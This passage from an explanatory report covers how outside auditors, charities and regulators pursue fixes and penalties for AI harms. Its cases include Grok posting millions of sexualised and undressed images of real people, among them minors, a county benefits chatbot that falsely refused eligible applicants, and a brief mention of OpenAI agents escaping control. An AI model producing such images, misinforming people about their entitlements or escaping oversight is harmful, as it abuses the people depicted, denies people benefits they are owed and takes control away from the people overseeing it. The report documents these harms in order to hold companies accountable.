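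Companies have a strong reason to resist recording incidents, however. McGregor points out that an opposing lawyer would want to find a frank internal account of how a product hurt someone. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social-media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. A company that expects to be sued may investigate less or write less down. Aviation encourages reports by treating a first failure as a chance to learn rather than punishing it.

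McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That might make products safer, but it would add nothing to the public record. It could also keep useful evidence from people who deserve compensation. A law could reduce this conflict by letting engineers report confidentially to a safety body while still letting victims obtain the underlying logs in court.

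An official register would also have weaknesses. NIST's backlog shows that a government database can run short of staff, and officials can leave findings unpublished, as happened with the CAMLIS exercise. A legal duty to report usually covers only the most serious harms. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has proposed a federated system of separate collections that share a standard format. That seems better than replacing the volunteers, because an independent database can still publish what a government would prefer to ignore.

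Governments have more experience with security flaws than with other software failures, and companies object less to sharing information about them. McGregor therefore recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents, label them clearly, and broaden the register later. This may be the most achievable plan, but it would address the county's two problems in the wrong order. The register would accept a report of the exposed conversations from the first day, while the resident who lost almost two months of food benefits would still depend on Atherton and a few volunteers to record her case.

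## Turning findings into fixes, rules and penalties

An entry in a public database doesn't require anyone to act. The vendor can leave the benefits chatbot as it is, other counties can buy it, and the resident who lost almost two months of food benefits still hasn't received them. To get a repair, a payment or a new rule, the charity has to persuade or compel someone. The stronger methods generally take longer, and most require proof of more than a failure rate.

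| Method | Evidence it needs | Who decides | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the developer, then a retest | A measured failure that others can reproduce | The developer | The developer ignores it, or repairs only the reported examples |
| Public naming | A comparison that holds up when the company attacks it | The developer, under pressure from customers and the press | The company disputes the method and waits for attention to fade |
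| Complaint to a regulator | A breach of a particular rule by someone the regulator supervises | The regulator | The rule doesn't cover the product, or the case takes years |
| Lawsuit | A claimant with a legal right and proof that someone violated it | A court | Money runs out, or a settlement keeps the evidence secret |
| Law that gives outside assessors a standing role | Enough documented cases to convince legislators | Legislators, then regulators | The law is too narrow, or nobody enforces it |

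### Asking the developer

Private requests work best when the repair is cheap and the company has something to lose. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives an example. Ofcom staff found that some accounts on the social network X could open age-restricted pornography without proof that their owners were adults. X changed the feature immediately after Ofcom raised the problem.

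Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so companies have a stronger reason to answer its questions than a charity's. Nobody knows how often requests from non-profits succeed, because companies rarely publish them. A retest on new cases at least provides evidence of whether a repair worked, so non-profits don't have to take the company's word for it. A retest doesn't help people the product harmed before the repair, so the request should include a separate remedy for them.

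### Public naming: the face-analysis audits

The best-known evidence that naming companies changes their products dates from 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) followed up on the companies named in the Gender Shades audit. That audit had tested how software sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ classified faces as male or female. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by gender and skin tone. The auditors sent the companies the results before publishing them in February 2018.

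In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three companies' current products. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
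| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The pattern suggests that the audit had an effect. All three named companies improved within about a year of the first test, and they improved most for the group they had served worst. But a good estimate of the effect of naming would compare two changes:

effect of naming = (named companies' change) − (unnamed companies' change)

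*Actionable Auditing* measures how much the named companies improved but not how much Amazon and Kairos did, because nobody had tested those two in 2017. They might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The companies also differed in money, staff and customers, and there were only five of them. Because the named companies knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, some of their gains may not have carried over to other pictures. A stronger study would measure every company, name half of them at random, and then measure them all again.

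Amazon at first disputed the audit that named it. The company objected that the study had tested how well its software classified faces, not how well it matched faces to identities, which is what police use it for, and that the study had not used the latest version. In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its face-recognition service for a year, but the mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd probably influenced that decision at least as much as the audit did. A lower error rate would not have satisfied many of the protesters, who opposed police face recognition even when it was accurate.

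### Audits that change nothing

Gender Shades may be famous partly because it was unusual. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI Auditing*, examined audits by academics, journalists, civil-society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some led to the accountability their authors wanted. They link success to an audit's design, method and the institutions around it. Even a technically excellent study gives nobody a reason to respond if it doesn't name the product and is published where no regulator or customer will read it.

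Even a legal duty to audit can have little effect. The New York City law that the Center for Democracy and Technology criticised requires employers to publish bias audits of their automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. Employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough for the law to apply. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer with no published report broke the law, uses no such tool, or decided that its tool doesn't count.

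### The Grok images: counting them

In late 2025 users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok has its own account on X, so a user could reply to a stranger's picture with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered image publicly. Several groups tried to measure how often this happened.

The first large analysis was *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published on 5 January for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted and used Google's Gemini model to record whether each showed a person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a count by Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher who followed Grok's account for 24 hours.

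Two larger estimates appeared on 22 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results. The New York Times (2026) made a deliberately conservative estimate that covered only women.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
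|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 9 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |

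The percentages differ mainly because the counts used different definitions. All four support the conclusion that Grok was producing such images on a huge scale, and their agreement is stronger evidence than any single count.

The centre's figure of 3 million looks very precise. With 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000, sampling error alone gives a range of only 2.97 to 3.03 million. Mistakes by the AI classifier matter far more. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that the classifier had an F1 score of 95%. That score combines precision (the share of flagged images that really were sexualised) with recall (the share of sexualised images that it flagged). If both were 95%, the errors would cancel out and the total would stand. But precision of 91% and recall of 99.5% produce the same F1 score, and then the true total would be:

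3.0 million × 0.91 / 0.995 ≈ 2.75 million

With the two figures reversed, it would be about 3.3 million. Publishing precision and recall separately would have settled this.

The centre found 101 likely cases involving children in its sample, which it checked by hand, and from these estimated a total of about 23,000. Allowing for sampling error, the total could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

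Others then claimed more than the evidence supported. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the centre cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or prompts, or determined whether anyone had consented. Yet the machine-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all 3 million images non-consensual. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, turns the estimate for children into "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Some sexualised pictures of children may not meet the legal definition of abuse material, so Vergnolle's claim needs a legal judgement as well as a count.

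The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that its analysts, who have the authority to judge whether images are illegal, had confirmed criminal imagery of girls aged 11 to 13. The images were apparently made with Grok's separate image tool. The report gives no total, but a few confirmed images are more useful to a prosecutor than an estimate.

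### The Grok images: what followed

X at first put the responsibility on its users. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers, and on 15 January it said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

This case is more informative than most because AI Forensics repeated its count. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Some of the fall may reflect a change in users, since verified users made only 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a drop. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd*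 also concludes that even basic safeguards can reduce the abuse.

The fix was incomplete, as AI Forensics could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals on 20 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the standalone app reportedly continued to undress real people in images after X restricted the feature. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a later report of similar material.

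Governments moved quickly. AI Forensics lists these steps, all in January 2026:

- **2 January:** French authorities opened an investigation after two members of parliament raised the matter.
- **8 January:** The European Commission extended an order for X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year.
- **12 January:** Ofcom opened its investigation. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.
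- **14 January:** California's attorney general opened an investigation.

The timing limits how much the counts can have caused. The French investigation began three days before AI Forensics published anything, and X announced its safeguards a week before the estimate of 3 million appeared. Victims, journalists and politicians had already forced a response. The non-profits measured the scale of the problem, provided evidence that the first fixes were partial, and gave investigators material. AI Forensics passed what it found in about 2,000 of Grok's conversations to French regulators and to a French organisation that handles reports of child abuse images.

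Penalties have been much slower. By 14 October Ofcom had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and had made no provisional finding. The European Commission's investigation was still unresolved on 3 December. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three published annual reports on the risks of its service, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. She argues that a platform should not be able to leave a built-in service out of its self-assessment.

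Regulators also have less power over Grok outside X. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom warned that British law limits action against standalone chatbots, and AI Forensics notes that the EU's platform law did not cover Grok's own website and app. A company under pressure over one service could therefore keep offering the same capability on another.

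An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of the ones it had. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to want both. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found about one in six of the women depicted in, or associated with, deepfake pornography. "Associated" is a broad term here, as they found live manipulated images of only eight members, all women. Much of the material was on small, often offshore sites, to which the EU's strictest duties do not apply, and the rules rely on victims to find and report it.

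### Complaints to regulators

A complaint has to identify a rule and someone who broke it, and a high failure rate may prove neither. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users and organisations acting for them can complain about an online platform to a national coordinator. Under the EU's AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but a ruling is not guaranteed.

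The Digital Services Act also helps outsiders gather evidence. Researchers who meet its conditions, including some at non-profits, can request data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into AI-generated sexual images, so researchers with a legal right to data may still not get any.

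Enforcement is also slow, and a company can release several generations of a chatbot before a case ends. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and announced a preliminary finding on 3 December 2026 that the company had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta can now inspect the file and reply, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. The Commission can adopt a final decision and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover only after these steps.

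A regulator can act faster if it has the power to intervene before an inquiry ends, as Brazil's did in 2024. In June that year Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train AI on Brazilians' public posts. The consumer group Idec asked the authorities to step in. On 2 July Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it disobeyed. The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier for them to object, and leave out the accounts of people under 18.

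The ANPD opened the case on its own initiative, so Idec can't claim all the credit. The evidence was also unusually simple. Meta had announced the disputed practice in its own policy, so nobody needed to test a model. The result was a compromise, because Meta could continue training on adults' posts unless those adults objected.

Blocking a product, as Malaysia and Indonesia did with Grok, is faster still and gives the company an immediate reason to negotiate. It also cuts off harmless uses, and a government that blocks a chatbot because people use it to abuse women can use the same power to suppress criticism of ministers. A non-profit that asks for a block should therefore say what fix would end it.

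### Going to court

A group that has only counted harmful images usually can't sue over them, because courts require a claimant who has been injured. In January Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI over explicit deepfakes of her. Plaintiffs in other lawsuits accuse the company of training Grok on child abuse material and of omitting standard safeguards. These are still allegations. A court can, however, order a company to hand over internal documents that outside testers can't get. Non-profits can help by finding claimants, explaining the technology or providing their test records.

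A group can also sue in its own name when the law gives it a right to information. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, did this in September 2026 to find out how the US government reviews AI models before their release.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) traces the review to an executive order of 2 June. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to certain powerful models. Selected "trusted partners" could then use them before the public. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe it.

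Protect Democracy points out that this secrecy keeps independent evaluators from knowing whether the government tests for failures like the escape of OpenAI's agents, so they can't tell whether their own work duplicates the official tests or fills a gap. No one can check the official result either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the models first.

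On 7 August Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records, subject to exemptions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record backlog of requests in the 2025 financial year, and says the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete even simple ones. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued four agencies, asking the court to make them produce the records, and justify anything they withheld, by 30 September (Protect Democracy, 2026).

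The two sides reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the government withheld everything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of 30 records, 60 pages in all:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government offered as the record of its legal authority;
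- 28 emails and letters to AI companies that identify trusted partners, 46 pages in all.

The government argued that disclosing material it withheld on security grounds could cause "grave damage to national security". The case for hiding the partners' names is reasonable, since spies might attack organisations with early access to powerful models. The case for hiding the whole framework is weaker, because the national security exemption covers properly classified records and the White House official had reportedly described the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it since, or the official may have been wrong.

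Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons. So far the lawsuit has established that the documents exist, how long they are and when officials wrote them, but not what a developer must do to pass the review. A judge could still order the release of some of the documents, but several more models may have gone through the review by then.

### Duties, promises and bills

Legislators have begun to give outsiders a more permanent role, though press releases often mix plans with laws already in force. Here is the position as of early December 2026.

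| Measure | Status | What it requires or promises |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Very large platforms assess their risks, pay for yearly independent audits and give qualifying researchers data |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories use independent external evaluators for the most capable models, with exceptions |
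| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers publish safety frameworks; developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
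| White House Accord | Promise | Six companies form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| Three proposals in the US Congress | Not law | A federal regulator, evaluations and a power to block dangerous models |

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, so there is no evidence yet about who will do them or what they will find.

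California's law, SB 53, gives the public a smaller role, but one it can use now. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as from developers. A non-profit that found such an incident could report it without the company's help. However, only the attorney general can seek penalties. An incident also has to involve something like a death, an injury or a loss of control over a model, so the benefits chatbot case would not qualify.

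Framework laws also let developers write much of the standard they must meet, so regulators can enforce more against a cautious company that makes detailed promises than against one that promises little. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, so embarrassment may deter these companies more than the fine.

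The White House Accord applies sooner but is only a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the December deadline for hiring external auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after that deadline. Outsiders can check on 1 January whether each company has named an auditor, but they cannot judge the audits until the companies disclose what the auditors may examine and publish.

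Congress might make such work compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer, describes Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. None of the three would override stronger state laws. A non-profit can cite these proposals to show where policy may be heading but can't base a complaint on them.

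### The benefits chatbot: a retest and a complaint

On 4 December the vendor of the county's chatbot tells the charity that the chatbot went wrong mainly because it relied on the state's Spanish guidance, which still contained last year's lower income limits. The state has corrected the text, and the vendor has released a new version.

The charity retests the system with 60 new situations in each language. It finds no wrong refusals in Spanish and 5 in English, about as many as before. The vendor has closed the gap between the languages, but the fault they shared remains in English, so the charity reports the English failures as a separate flaw.

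The county considers the matter finished. It declines to contact people the old version turned away, because they never applied and it has no open cases for them. The charity sees no use in making another request, and the local press has already covered its report, so it prepares a complaint.

The charity's lawyer advises against relying on a discrimination claim. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that private parties can't sue under federal civil-rights rules merely because a publicly funded programme affects one group worse than another; they have to show intentional discrimination. The charity can prove a gap of 20 percentage points, but an outdated document suggests carelessness rather than intent. So on 14 December the charity complains to the state agency that the county gave residents false information about their eligibility and discouraged them from applying.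 That complaint doesn't depend on the size of the gap or the reason for it.

The charity attaches the resident's saved conversation, with her permission, along with the benefits lawyer's opinion, both sets of test results, proof that the county received the first notice, and the vendor's explanation. It admits that the state's own text contributed to the error, since the agency would discover this anyway. It asks the agency to make the county:

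1. keep all the chatbot's logs until the case ends;
2. find and contact everyone it wrongly refused;
3. let those people apply as if they had done so on the day of the conversation, where the law allows;
4. have someone other than the vendor test both languages before each major update.

The first request turns out to be urgent because the vendor deletes logs after 90 days. The next morning, the agency orders the vendor to stop deleting them, which saves the logs back to mid-September. The charity could have saved another five weeks of logs by asking for this in its notice of 9 November.

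In February the agency upholds most of the complaint. The county finds about 600 accounts that received a wrong refusal and writes to their owners in both languages, and 210 of them apply. The agency also adds independent testing to the conditions for renewing the vendor's contract. But it refuses to backdate anyone's benefits, because under its rules benefits start from the date of a formal application. The resident has been receiving food benefits since she applied in December. Her lawyer appeals for the two months she lost.
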